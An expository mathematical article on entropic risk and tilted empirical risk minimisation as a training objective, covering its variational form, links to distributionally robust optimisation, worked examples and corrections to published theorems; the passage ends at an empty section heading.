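# Entropic risk as a training objective that gives more weight to high-loss examples

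## From average loss to entropic risk

Entropic risk summarises many losses in one number, giving large losses more weight than an ordinary average does. Economists, control engineers and insurance mathematicians used it for decades before machine-learning researchers adopted it as a training objective, the quantity that training minimises. That quantity is usually the average loss, which can be low even when a model fails badly on a few inputs. Replacing the average with the entropic risk gives those failures more influence on training, and a single number, the order t, controls how much more.

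### What ordinary training minimises

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on one example. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Neural networks that classify or predict text usually train on the logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. This loss has no upper limit because that probability can be arbitrarily close to zero.

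Given N training examples, ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest average loss:

average loss = (1/N) × (loss₁ + loss₂ + … + loss_N)

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk, and the practice of minimising it empirical risk minimisation, or ERM.

Take four examples with losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0. If these are logarithmic losses, the model gave the correct answer a probability of about 90%, 82%, 74% and 14%. The average loss is 0.65, well above three of the losses and well below the fourth. A second model with a loss of exactly 0.65 on every example (a probability of about 52% each time) has the same average, so the two models are equally good under ERM. The problem gets worse as the dataset grows, because a few high-loss examples then have less effect on the average. In a set of a million examples, a hundred with a loss of 20 each together add only 0.002 to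 the average.

Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) give a geometric example in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*. Points in the plane carry a label y of +1 or −1. With probability 1 − ε the point is y × (α, 1), where α is a small positive number, and with probability ε it is y × (α, −2α). A classifier that uses only the sign of the first coordinate gets every point right. One that uses only the sign of the second gets every common point right and every rare point wrong, so its average zero-one loss is ε. If ε is one in a thousand, that average makes the classifier look excellent despite its failure on the rare points.

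Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler set out two good reasons for the average's popularity before arguing against them. The first is that the average suits stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, which draws a few examples at random and adjusts the model to reduce their loss. The gradient of a randomly drawn example's loss is, in expectation, the gradient of the average loss, so each step takes little computation and points the right way on average. The second reason is statistical. Performance on unseen data is what matters, and the standard bounds give roughly the same guarantee for a model with no training mistakes as for one with a few. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler answer that those bounds are upper bounds and often loose. When data mix typical and rare cases, they argue, a handful of rare examples can be enough to learn the rare case, provided that training fits them.

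### The maximum loss

The obvious alternative is to minimise the largest loss on any training example. This is a stronger requirement, because if the maximum is below some threshold, the average must be too, but the reverse does not hold. For the four losses above, the maximum is 2.0.

The maximum loss has an equally obvious defect, because it depends only on the worst example. Suppose the three small losses all rise to 1.9 while the fourth stays at 2.0. The average nearly triples, from 0.65 to about 1.93, but the maximum does not change. If the worst example has the wrong label, that error drives the whole of training. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler concede that one outlier can make the minimiser of the maximum loss meaningless.

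The maximum is also awkward to minimise. As the model's parameters change, the example with the highest loss can change too, and the slope of the maximum jumps when it does. In *On Solving Large-Scale Finite Minimax Problems using Exponential Smoothing*, Pee and Royset (2011) identify this lack of a derivative as the main challenge in such problems, because standard methods for unconstrained optimisation assume a smooth function and so do not apply directly.

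### The log of an average of exponentials

The entropic risk of order t, for t above 0, is

R_t = (1/t) log E[exp(t × loss)]

Here E stands for the average over examples and log is the natural logarithm. The formula multiplies each loss by t, takes the exponential, averages the results, takes the logarithm of that average, and divides by t. On a finite training set, E is the mean over the N examples, and the result is the tilted empirical risk. Over a population, E is an expectation, which can be infinite if very large losses are not rare enough.

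With t = 1, the exponentials of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0 are about 1.11, 1.22, 1.35 and 7.39. Their mean is about 2.77, and R_1 is the logarithm of that mean, about 1.02. The worst example supplies two thirds of the sum of exponentials, although it is only one of four examples. With t = 5, the worst example's exponential is about 22,026 out of a total of 22,035, and R_5 is about 1.72.

The outer logarithm and the division by t undo the exponential, which returns the result to units of loss. If every example has the same loss c, then R_t equals c for any t. These outer steps make R_t easier to interpret and to compare with an average or maximum loss, but they don't affect which model is chosen. The logarithm is an increasing function, so the model with the smallest R_t also has the smallest average of exp(t × loss).

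| Losses on four examples | Average | R_1 | R_5 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 2.0 | 0.65 | 1.02 | 1.72 | 2.0 |
| 0.65, 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 1.9, 1.9, 1.9, 2.0 | 1.93 | 1.93 | 1.93 | 2.0 |

The first and second rows have the same average loss, and the first and third have the same maximum, but each of the two entropic risks takes a different value in every row. R_t lies between the average and the maximum, approaching the average as t shrinks to zero and the maximum as t grows without limit. Unlike the maximum, it is smooth at every finite t as long as the individual losses are smooth.

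### KL divergence, and why the risk is "entropic"

Nothing in the formula for R_t looks like entropy. The name comes from an equivalent form of the same quantity, which uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, also known as relative entropy. For two probability distributions q and p over the same examples,

KL(q||p) = E_q[log(q/p)]

where E_q is the average under q. For each example, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under q and its probability under p, then average those logarithms using q's probabilities. The result is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is infinite if q gives weight to something that p rules out.

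For the four examples, let p be the uniform distribution, with a quarter of the weight on each. Let q put half its weight on the worst example and a sixth on each of the others. The average loss is 0.65 under p and 1.10 under q. KL(q||p) is about 0.14, while KL(p||q) is about 0.13, because KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Moving all of q's weight onto the worst example raises the average loss to 2.0 and KL(q||p) to log 4, about 1.39.

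Leaving the example weights unchanged gives the average loss, and putting all the weight on the example with the highest loss gives the maximum loss. R_t lies between the two. It is the maximum, over an adversary's choice of weights q, of the average loss under q minus a penalty of (1/t) × KL(q||p) for moving the weights away from p.

### Where the formula came from

The oldest of these lines of work concerns choice under uncertainty. Suppose someone's dislike of a loss grows as exp(t × loss), and they judge a gamble by the average of that dislike. The sure loss c that is exactly as bad as the gamble satisfies exp(t × c) = E[exp(t × loss)], and solving for c gives R_t. Economists call c the certainty equivalent and the underlying scale exponential utility. At t = 1, this person would be indifferent between a sure loss of 1.02 and a random draw from the four losses, so they would accept a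 sure loss up to 0.37 above the average to avoid the uncertainty. Exponential utility is said to have constant risk aversion because adding a fixed amount to every outcome leaves that 0.37 unchanged.

Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, extended this to sequential decisions. A Markov decision process moves from state to state, producing rewards that depend on the state and the decision-maker's actions. Howard and Matheson maximised the certainty equivalent of the total reward, with constant risk sensitivity. They adapted both standard solution methods, value iteration for processes that end and policy iteration for those that run indefinitely. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, a problem with many steps can still be solved one step at a time.

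In the same year, Kort and Bertsekas arrived at the exponential while working on constrained minimisation in numerical optimisation, rather than on attitudes to risk. Tseng and Bertsekas (1993), in *On the convergence of the exponential multiplier method for convex programming*, describe the method. It adds an exponential penalty for each constraint, minimises the penalised function, multiplies each constraint's weight by the exponential of its scaled violation, and repeats. This update raises the weight of violated constraints and lowers that of satisfied ones. The main attraction was that the penalised function is twice differentiable wherever the original functions are, so fast Newton-type methods can minimise it. Later authors used the exponential to build a smooth approximation to a maximum, a technique that Pee and Royset credit Kort and Bertsekas with introducing.

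That version uses a sum of exponentials, whereas R_t uses a mean. For q functions and a precision parameter p, the smoothed maximum is (1/p) log of the sum of exp(p × value), which exceeds R_p by log(q)/p. It is above the true maximum and decreases towards it as p grows, while R_t increases towards the maximum from below. For the four losses at order 1, the sum version gives about 2.40 and the mean version about 1.02. The gap does not depend on the model, so both versions have the same minimiser.

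The name and general theory of entropic risk come from finance and insurance, where a risk measure is a rule for how much capital a firm must hold against an uncertain position. A risk measure is convex if a better position never requires more capital, adding cash reduces the requirement by exactly that amount, and a mix of two positions never requires more capital than the worse of the two. The entropic risk measure is a leading example. In *Convex Capital Requirements for Large Portfolios*, Föllmer and Knispel (2011) attribute the convex theory to Föllmer and Schied and to Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin, with an earlier actuarial version by Deprez and Gerber.

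Föllmer and Knispel point out that the entropic risk of a sum of independent positions is the sum of their entropic risks. An insurer using this measure would therefore need the same capital per contract however many independent contracts it pooled, which is odd because pooling is supposed to reduce that figure. This additivity comes from the same algebra that made the exponential convenient for Howard and Matheson.

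In machine learning, this objective is called tilted empirical risk minimisation (TERM). *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2020), presented at ICLR in 2021, treated it as a general replacement for ERM, with t set according to the kind of problem. The expanded journal version, *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2023), traces exponential tilting through statistics, probability, information theory and optimisation. Probabilists, for instance, use the average of exp(t × X) to bound the chance that a random quantity X is very large. The formula was not new, as Li (2021) acknowledges in a short account for general readers, also titled *Tilted empirical risk minimization*. It had already been used in scattered work on robust regression and sequential decision-making, but had not been studied systematically as a training objective.

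### Signs and symbols

Several fields invented the formula separately, so the notation is inconsistent. The sign convention causes the worst confusion. In finance the random quantity is usually a payoff, and *Entropy Coherent and Entropy Convex Measures of Risk* (Laeven, 2011) states the usual convention that positive values are gains, which puts a minus sign in the exponential. Using losses in place of gains in that formula gives −0.43 for the four losses at order 1. Even with the sign flipped back, 0.43 is below the plain average, because the formula has given the worst example the least weight.

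| Source | Formula | Quantity inside | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | (1/t) log mean exp(t × f) | loss f | none |
| Pee and Royset | (1/p) log sum exp(p × f) | value f to keep small | t = p, then subtract log(q)/p |
| Föllmer and Knispel | (1/γ) log E[exp(−γX)] | gain X | t = γ, loss = −X |
| Some control papers | −(2/θ) log E[exp(−θG/2)] | cost G | t = −θ/2 |
| Temperature form | τ log E[exp(loss/τ)] | loss | t = 1/τ |

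In the control convention, a negative θ means risk aversion. Some papers on decision processes apply the formula to rewards without a minus sign, so a positive parameter means risk seeking. Other authors write β or λ. *On optimum strategies for minimizing the exponential moments* (2011) uses α and omits the outer logarithm, minimising E[exp(α × loss)].

From here on, higher losses are always worse, t is positive unless stated otherwise, and formulas from every source are converted to use t. The main exception to positive t is TERM with negative t, which Li and colleagues use to reduce the influence of high-loss examples when those examples are mostly noise.

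## The entropic risk as a maximisation over reweightings of the data

Let p put weight 1/N on each of the N training examples, and let q be any set of non-negative weights on them that add up to one. For every t above 0,

R_t = max over q of { E_q[loss] − (1/t) KL(q||p) }

This is the Donsker-Varadhan identity, also known as the variational form of the entropic risk. The maximisation can be described as an adversary that chooses q, with the quantity in braces as its score. The score includes a penalty of 1/t per unit of KL divergence, so a smaller t penalises reweighting more.

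Training on R_t therefore means finding the model that minimises a maximum over weights. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) has the same structure, because it trains a model against the worst distribution in a set around the observed data.

### Proof for a finite dataset

The proof starts by writing down the adversary's best choice, the tilted weights:

q*_i = p_i exp(t × loss_i) / E_p[exp(t × loss)]

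The denominator makes the weights add up to one. By the definition of R_t it also equals exp(t × R_t), so dividing by p_i and taking logarithms gives

log(q*_i / p_i) = t × (loss_i − R_t)

Each loss is therefore R_t plus (1/t) log(q*_i / p_i). Now average the losses under an arbitrary q and subtract the adversary's penalty:

E_q[loss] − (1/t) KL(q||p)
= R_t + (1/t) E_q[log(q*/p) − log(q/p)]
= R_t − (1/t) E_q[log(q/q*)]
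= R_t − (1/t) KL(q||q*)

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so q* scores exactly R_t and every other q scores less.

The only outside fact in this argument is that KL divergence is never negative, which follows from log x ≤ x − 1. For any two sets of weights q and r, setting x = r_i/q_i and averaging under q gives −KL(q||r) ≤ E_q[r/q] − 1. E_q[r/q] is the sum of r's weights on the examples where q is positive. This sum is at most one, so the right side is at most zero. Equality in log x ≤ x − 1 requires x = 1, so the divergence is zero only when q and r are the same.

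For the losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0 at t = 1, the tilted weights are about 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.67. The table compares them with three other choices of weights.

| Weights q | Average loss under q | KL from p | Score | Shortfall from R_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter on each example | 0.650 | 0 | 0.650 | 0.368 |
| Half on the worst, a sixth on each other | 1.100 | 0.144 | 0.956 | 0.061 |
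| Tilted weights | 1.404 | 0.387 | 1.018 | 0 |
| Everything on the worst | 2.000 | 1.386 | 0.614 | 0.404 |

To four decimals, the tilted weights give a score of 1.4042 − 0.3867 = 1.0175, which matches R_1 computed directly from the formula. In each row, the score falls short of R_1 by KL(q||q*), consistent with the proof. At this penalty strength, putting all the weight on the worst example gives a lower score than keeping the original weights.

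### Credit and conditions

Physicists call the tilted weights the Gibbs distribution. Gibbs showed that, for a system whose states have different energies, weights proportional to exp(−energy/temperature) minimise the average energy minus temperature times entropy. Replacing energy with minus the loss, and temperature with 1/t, turns his minimisation into the adversary's maximisation. *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017) describes the modern statement of this result as essentially Gibbs's principle, and traces rigorous versions back at least to Kullback's work in information theory and Sanov's on the probabilities of rare events. For finite sets, *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) proves that the Gibbs distribution is the only maximiser.

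Donsker and Varadhan published their version in the 1970s, in work on the long-run behaviour of random processes. Their names also go with a mirror-image formula, which *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives in this form:

KL(q||p) = supremum over bounded functions f of { E_q[f] − log E_p[exp(f)] }

Here the two distributions are fixed and the function varies, whereas in the entropic risk the function (t times the loss) is fixed and the distribution varies. Both formulas come from the same inequality. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) proves the mirror image on a finite set, also by subtracting one KL divergence from another. Li and colleagues cite a 1997 book by Dupuis and Ellis for the variational form.

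On a finite dataset with finite losses, the identity needs no further conditions. For a population, *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (Buhai, 2026) gives two conditions. If E[exp(t × loss)] is finite, the identity holds with a supremum, so the adversary can get arbitrarily close to R_t. If E[|loss| × exp(t × loss)] is also finite, the tilted distribution reaches R_t exactly.

The first condition can easily fail. Suppose losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. For t below 1, the tilted distribution is also exponential, with mean 1/(1 − t), so at t = 0.5 the adversary doubles the average loss. For t at or above 1, R_t is infinite, because the adversary can keep stretching the distribution so that the average loss minus the penalty grows without limit. Cases where only the second condition fails are more contrived. One example is a loss with density proportional to exp(−x)/(1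 + x)² on the positive numbers, at t = 1. R_1 is finite, but the tilted distribution has infinite average loss and infinite KL divergence, so its score is infinity minus infinity.

### The companion identity

Putting q = p into the last line of the proof removes the penalty on the left and leaves

R_t = average loss + (1/t) KL(p||q*)

Li and colleagues derive this version separately and interpret it as ordinary training plus a regulariser, a term that steers training towards some models over others. The regulariser is zero when every example has the same loss and positive otherwise, so it penalises unequal losses. For the four losses at t = 1, it is the 0.368 in the first row of the table, and adding it to 0.650 gives R_1.

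This KL divergence takes its arguments in the opposite order from the adversary's penalty. The variational form subtracts KL(q*||p) from the tilted average, and the companion identity adds KL(p||q*) to the plain one. At t = 1, KL(q*||p) is 0.387 and KL(p||q*) is 0.368, close enough that a numerical check could miss a mix-up between them. At t = 5 they are about 1.38 and 5.36. With four examples, KL(q*||p) can never exceed log 4, but KL(p||q*) grows without limit as the tilted weights on the three easy examples approach zero.

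### The gradient is a weighted average

Gradient-based training uses R_t only through its gradient, the vector of slopes with respect to the model's parameters. Write ∇ for that gradient. Differentiating the formula for R_t gives

∇R_t = (1/t) × E_p[t exp(t × loss) ∇loss] / E_p[exp(t × loss)] = sum over i of q*_i ∇loss_i

The factor t cancels, leaving the average of the examples' gradients under the tilted weights. Ordinary training averages the same gradients with weight 1/N each. Entropic risk therefore emphasises high-loss examples by giving their gradients more weight. The example with the highest of the four losses has weight 0.67 instead of 0.25, so if its loss rises by 0.01, R_1 rises by about 0.0067, while the average loss rises by 0.0025.

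The variational form gives the same result without differentiating an exponential. A small change in the parameters changes the losses and also shifts the adversary's best weights. The shift in weights has no first-order effect on the adversary's best score, because the score is flat in the weights at its maximum. The penalty term contains no model parameters, so the gradient of R_t is the gradient of the weighted loss with the weights frozen at q*. Economists call this argument the envelope theorem. A training step can therefore compute the tilted weights, treat them as constants, and differentiate the weighted loss. Because the weights depend on every loss in the dataset, this gradient is harder to estimate from a minibatch (a small random sample) than the ordinary one.

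The ratio between two examples' weights is exp(t × the difference in their losses), whatever the rest of the data look like. Whether an example gains or loses weight relative to ordinary training does depend on the rest. In the form that Li and colleagues give,

q*_i = (1/N) exp(t × (loss_i − R_t))

so an example gets more than its usual share only if its loss exceeds R_t, which is a higher bar than exceeding the average. Change the third of the four losses from 0.3 to 0.9. The average becomes 0.80 and R_1 becomes about 1.11. The third example now has an above-average loss, yet its weight is 0.20, less than the 0.25 it would have in ordinary training.

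An example with a tiny gradient contributes little to the gradient of R_t, however large its weight. Because the weights add up to one, the gradient of R_t can be no longer than the longest gradient of any single example, even though the objective contains exponentials.

Replacing the average loss with R_t also keeps a convex problem convex. A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, which means that every local minimum is global. If every example's loss is convex in the parameters, so is the adversary's score for each fixed q. R_t is the maximum of these scores over q, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. The losses of neural networks, however, are not convex in the parameters.

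### A limit in place of a price

Much of the DRO literature gives the adversary a budget instead of a price. The adversary may use any weights within KL divergence ε of the data, at no cost, and nothing beyond. Let W(ε) be the largest average loss it can reach:

W(ε) = max of E_q[loss] over all q with KL(q||p) ≤ ε

Spreading all the weight evenly over a fraction α of the examples has a KL divergence of log(1/α) from the uniform weighting. A radius of about 3.0 therefore lets the adversary give zero weight to 95% of the data.

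The constrained form is closely related to the entropic risk:

W(ε) = min over t above 0 of { R_t + ε/t }

One half of the proof follows directly from the variational form. For any q within the radius and any t, E_q[loss] ≤ R_t + (1/t) KL(q||p) ≤ R_t + ε/t, so R_t + ε/t is an upper bound on W(ε) for every t.

For the other half, we need a t for which the bound is exact. As t increases from zero, KL(q*||p) increases continuously from zero, at a rate of t times the variance of the loss under q*. We choose the t at which this divergence equals ε. The tilted weights then lie within the radius, and their average loss is R_t + ε/t. This attains the upper bound, so W(ε) equals it.

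This is an instance of Lagrangian duality, which replaces a hard limit with a penalty and then chooses the penalty rate that gives the tightest bound. Here the penalty is 1/t per unit of KL divergence. For the four losses and a radius of 0.387, the bound is about 1.60 at t = 0.5, 1.40 at t = 1 and 1.80 at t = 5. The bound is lowest at t = 1, where the KL divergence of the tilted weights equals the radius, and it matches the average loss under those weights, listed in the table as 1.404.

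For a large enough radius ε, no finite t corresponds to it. If k of the N examples tie for the highest loss, moving all the weight onto them requires a radius of at least log(N/k). Once ε reaches that value, the worst-case reweighting gives the maximum loss, which R_t + ε/t approaches only as t goes to infinity. Over a population, setting ε = log(1/α) makes the minimum of R_t + ε/t over t equal to the entropic value at risk, a risk measure in the same family as conditional value at risk.

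Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, prove the duality by a more general route. They use Slater's condition, which guarantees that a convex problem has no duality gap if some point satisfies the constraint strictly. The unchanged data satisfy it strictly because their KL divergence is zero. Their objective both limits the adversary to a KL radius and penalises the divergence with a fixed coefficient κ, which they include for numerical stability. The order t is then 1/(λ + κ), where λ ≥ 0 is the multiplier for the radius, so t cannot exceed 1/κ. Without the fixed penalty, t would go to infinity on a minibatch where the radius is large enough for the adversary to put all the weight on the worst example.

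### A fixed order is not a fixed radius

Training at a fixed t uses the penalised form, but authors often describe it as protection against every reweighting within some KL radius, which is the constrained form. *Risk-Entropic Flow Matching* (Ramezani and Englard, 2025) states the penalised identity correctly, then concludes that training minimises the worst loss over "all KL bounded reweightings". Li and colleagues also give a correct penalised formula but describe it as restricting the reweightings to a KL ball.

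At any point in training, the two forms give the same worst-case weights if the radius is set to KL(q*||p) for the given t. But that radius depends on the losses, so it changes as the model learns. At t = 1, the four original losses correspond to a radius of 0.387. If training changes the losses to 0.3, 0.35, 0.4 and 0.9, the matching radius at t = 1 falls to about 0.034. Keeping the radius at 0.387 would require t to rise to about 3.3.

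With a fixed t, the reweighting therefore becomes gentler as the losses become more equal. With a fixed radius, the worst-case weights stay just as far from the original data, which requires a larger t. A change of units also affects the worst-case weights only when t is fixed. For example, measuring logarithmic loss in bits instead of natural units multiplies every loss by about 1.44, which makes those weights more concentrated.

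Algorithms for the constrained form have to handle this changing t. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) treats the search for the multiplier as the second stage of a two-stage problem, after the first stage has fixed the decision. Zhang and colleagues, in one version of their method, solve for λ again at every training step using bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval containing the answer. In their run on the language model Mistral-7B, λ fell quickly, so the order t rose.

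*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025) includes a proposition titled "KL-ball DRO equals entropic risk". The proposition's formula minimises over t, but the training objective built on it keeps t fixed and optionally adds a term, ε/t, to enforce robustness within radius ε. By the first half of the duality proof, adding this term gives a valid upper bound on the worst loss in the ball. However, the term is constant when t is fixed, so it changes the reported value of the objective but not which model training selects.

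The equivalence between the two forms concerns finished models. Suppose a model minimises the worst loss within radius ε, and t is the order that gives the minimum in the duality formula for that model. The same model then also minimises R_t, because R_t + ε/t equals W(ε) for this model and is at least W(ε) for every other. Conversely, if the losses are convex in the parameters, a minimiser of R_t also minimises the worst loss within the radius KL(q*||p) measured at that minimiser. The matching t or ε is difficult to find in advance because it depends on the losses of the trained model.

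### What the adversary cannot do

In both forms the adversary can only change how much each existing example counts. KL(q||p) is infinite if q gives any weight to something outside the data, so any positive penalty coefficient or finite radius rules out such a q. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* notes that every distribution in a KL ball around a finite dataset puts all its weight on the observed points. If a set of road photographs contains none taken at night, no reweighting will add one. The adversary also cannot alter a pixel or correct a label, because each example is a fixed pair of input and label.

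A review with nearly the same title, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), describes this in terms of "suppressing" a scenario, which removes its probability, and "popping" one, which gives probability to a scenario that had none. KL divergence allows only suppression, while total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any event, allows both. At a finite t, tilting never fully suppresses a scenario, because each tilted weight is an exponential and therefore positive.

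The changes available to the adversary depend on how distance is measured. If the arguments are swapped, so that the limit applies to KL(p||q), the adversary can put weight on unseen points but cannot drop any observed example entirely. Optimal transport measures how much probability moves and how far, so a limit on it lets the adversary shift examples to new positions nearby. KL divergence doesn't depend on how close points are to each other. With equal starting weights, shifting weight from one photograph to an almost identical one changes the divergence by the same amount as shifting it to a completely different one.

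A practitioner who wants protection against new inputs must therefore include them in p before reweighting. Matymov and colleagues make p a distribution over transformations of the data, such as rotations, so that the adversary reweights transformations instead of single examples. Zhang and colleagues first run an attack that perturbs each harmful prompt's internal representation in the language model, then reweight the resulting losses. They caution that emphasising the hard attacks seen in training does not guarantee robustness to substantially different ones.

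## How the order t trades average loss against worst-case loss

For a given model, R_t rises from the average loss towards the maximum loss as t increases. The goal of training at a fixed t is to find the model with the lowest R_t. Two models' curves of R_t against t can cross, so changing t can change which model has the lower R_t.

### Why R_t never falls as t grows

In the variational form, t appears only in the penalty, (1/t) KL(q||p). Raising t makes this penalty smaller for every set of weights q, so no q gets a lower score than before and the highest score cannot fall. Li and colleagues state this result for generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, but the argument works for any losses, including those of a neural network.

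The envelope argument used earlier for the gradient also gives the slope of the curve:

dR_t/dt = KL(q*||p) / t²

For the losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, the slope of R_t with respect to t is 0.387 at t = 1 and about 0.055 at t = 5, where R_t is close to the maximum loss. The curve is flat only if every example has the same loss.

### The distance to the maximum

Let M be the largest of N losses. The sum of the N exponentials is at least exp(t × M), which is its largest term, and at most N times that. Dividing by N, taking the logarithm and dividing by t gives

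M − (log N)/t ≤ R_t ≤ M

As t grows, (log N)/t shrinks to zero, so R_t approaches the maximum loss. The lower bound is the adversary's score for putting all the weight on the worst example, a weighting whose KL divergence from equal weights is log N. For the four losses at t = 5, the lower bound is 1.7227 and R_5 is 1.7228.

A larger dataset needs a higher order t to guarantee that R_t is close to the maximum loss. For a million examples, log N is 13.8, so t must be about 138 to guarantee that R_t is within 0.1 of the maximum. If k examples tie for the highest loss, N/k replaces N in the lower bound.

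The change from average to maximum can also be abrupt. Doubling t can be enough to go from barely changing training to basing it almost entirely on one example. Suppose one example in a million has a loss of 20 and the rest have a loss of zero. At t = 0.5, the bad example has 2.2% of the tilted weight and R_t is about 0.04. At t = 1, it has 99.8% of the weight and R_t is about 6.19. The bad example outweighs all the others together once exp(20t) exceeds a million, at about t = 0.69.

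### Small t penalises variance

Write m for the mean of the losses and v for their variance. When t is small, expanding the exponential to second order gives

E[exp(t × loss)] ≈ 1 + tm + (t²/2)(v + m²)

because the average squared loss is v + m². Taking the logarithm, with log(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2, cancels the m² term. Dividing by t leaves

R_t ≈ m + (t/2) × v

Setting t to zero gives the average loss. For small positive t, training minimises the average plus a small penalty on variance. Li and colleagues describe this penalty as t times the variance, which is twice the correct amount.

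If the losses follow a Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance v, the formula is exact for every t. The average of exp(t × loss) is exp(tm + t²v/2), and taking the logarithm and dividing by t gives m + (t/2)v. The adversary's best response is to shift the whole distribution upwards by tv without changing its shape. This raises the average loss by tv and incurs a penalty of tv/2, so the net gain is tv/2.

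Most losses are not Gaussian. The next term in the expansion is t²/6 times the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is positive when a few losses are far above the rest. In that case, the variance formula understates R_t when t is small.

There is also an upper bound that holds for every t and needs only the range r, the gap between the largest and smallest loss. It comes from the function log E[exp(t × loss)], which equals t × R_t. At t = 0 this function is zero and its slope is m. Its second derivative at any t is the variance of the losses under the tilted weights. No set of weights can make that variance larger than r²/4, because every loss lies within r/2 of the midpoint of the range. Integrating twice and dividing by t gives

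R_t ≤ m + t × r²/8

Statisticians know this as Hoeffding's lemma. For the four losses, v is 0.6125 and r is 1.9.

| t | R_t | m + (t/2) × v | m + t × r²/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.682 | 0.681 | 0.695 |
| 0.5 | 0.823 | 0.803 | 0.876 |
| 1 | 1.018 | 0.956 | 1.101 |
| 5 | 1.723 | 2.181 | 2.906 |

At t = 5 both formulas exceed 2.0, the largest loss in the data. The variance formula is useless as an approximation there, and the range bound still holds but is weaker than the obvious bound R_t ≤ M.

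### A choice between two models

Model A has losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, and model B has losses of 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. Model A has the lower average loss, 0.65 against 0.80, but model B has the lower maximum loss.

| t | R_t of model A | R_t of model B | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 0.650 | 0.800 | A |
| 0.4 | 0.786 | 0.801 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.823 | 0.801 | B |
| 1 | 1.018 | 0.802 | B |
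| 5 | 1.723 | 0.812 | B |
| Infinite (maximum) | 2.000 | 0.900 | B |

The curves cross at about t = 0.44. Model B's curve is almost flat because its losses are very similar, so the crossing depends mainly on how fast model A's risk rises. The variance formula puts the crossing at about 0.49 because it doesn't capture the effect of model A's one very high loss.

Whether model B is better depends on what the losses measure. Suppose they are logarithmic losses on a two-class problem. Model A gives the correct class a probability above one half on three of the four examples. Model B gives it between 41% and just under 50%, so it picks the wrong class every time. A model that always answered 50% would have a loss of 0.693 on every example, and its R_t would be lower than model A's once t exceeds about 0.14. With logarithmic loss, a high order can therefore favour a model whose probabilities are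 always near 50% over one that is usually right and occasionally very wrong. A user may want that from a medical risk score, but it is a poor way to raise accuracy.

Using the zero-one loss instead removes the trade-off. If a model gets a fraction ε of the examples wrong, its entropic risk is (1/t) log(1 + ε × (exp(t) − 1)), which increases with ε at every t. Every order therefore ranks models by their error rate, as the average does. The order can change the ranking only when losses take more than two values.

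### What training gains and gives up

The bounds on R_t also limit what happens when training chooses among many models. Suppose training finds the model with the lowest R_t. Two guarantees follow:

its average loss ≤ lowest possible average + t × r²/8

its maximum loss ≤ lowest possible maximum + (log N)/t

Here r is the range of losses of the model with the lowest average loss. The first guarantee holds because the chosen model's average loss is at most its R_t, which is at most the R_t of the model with the lowest average, and Hoeffding's lemma bounds that last value. The second guarantee is proved the same way, starting from the model with the lowest maximum loss. Raising t loosens the limit on the average and tightens the limit on the maximum. Neither guarantee needs the losses to be convex, but both assume that training reaches the global minimum, which is usually impossible to check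 for a neural network.

It would be natural to expect more: that each increase in t gives a model with a higher average and a lower maximum. In their 2021 conference paper, Li and colleagues state a theorem to that effect for generalised linear models. It does not hold for every set of models. Take a dataset of 100 examples and two models:

| | Losses | Average | Variance | Maximum | R_1 | R_20 |
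|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0.51 on 99 examples, 1.5 on one | 0.520 | 0.010 | 1.5 | 0.527 | 1.270 |
| Model D | 0 on 50 examples, 1 on 50 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 1.0 | 0.620 | 0.965 |

Ordinary training (t = 0) selects model D, which has the lower average loss. At t = 1, model C has the lower entropic risk because its losses vary much less. At t = 20, model D has the lower risk again because a single bad example dominates model C's risk. Increasing t from 0 to 1 therefore raises the selected model's maximum loss, and increasing it from 1 to 20 lowers the average loss and makes the variance 25 times larger.

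Another theorem concerns the variance of the trained model's losses. The 2021 paper states that the ordinary variance falls as t rises, for every t. In the 2023 journal version, Li and colleagues narrow this claim to the t-tilted variance, which is the variance of the losses under the tilted weights. If a model is trained at order t and its tilted weights are held fixed, retraining at a slightly higher order gives losses whose variance under those weights is lower or unchanged. At t = 0 the tilted weights are equal, so the t-tilted variance is the ordinary variance. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a small positive t makes losses more even than ordinary training does, but it does not show that the ordinary variance keeps falling from t = 5 to t = 10.

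The theorem also assumes a generalised linear model, in which each example's loss has the form A(θ) − θ·T(x). Here θ is the parameter vector, A is a strongly convex function shared by all examples, and T(x) is a fixed summary of the example. Squared-error regression and logistic regression fit this form, subject to regularity conditions. Li and colleagues offer only experiments for neural networks, which do not fit it.

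The narrowing was necessary because the 2021 proof assumes that a product of three positive-definite matrices is positive in the direction of interest. This is true with one parameter, but with several parameters the product can be negative in some directions. The 2023 proof avoids this problem because its first and last matrices are identical. The 2021 proof of the trade-off between average and maximum loss relies on the same assumption, and that theorem is missing from the 2023 theory. Li and colleagues also narrowed a related result on how evenly the tilted weights spread over the examples.

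### Setting t in practice

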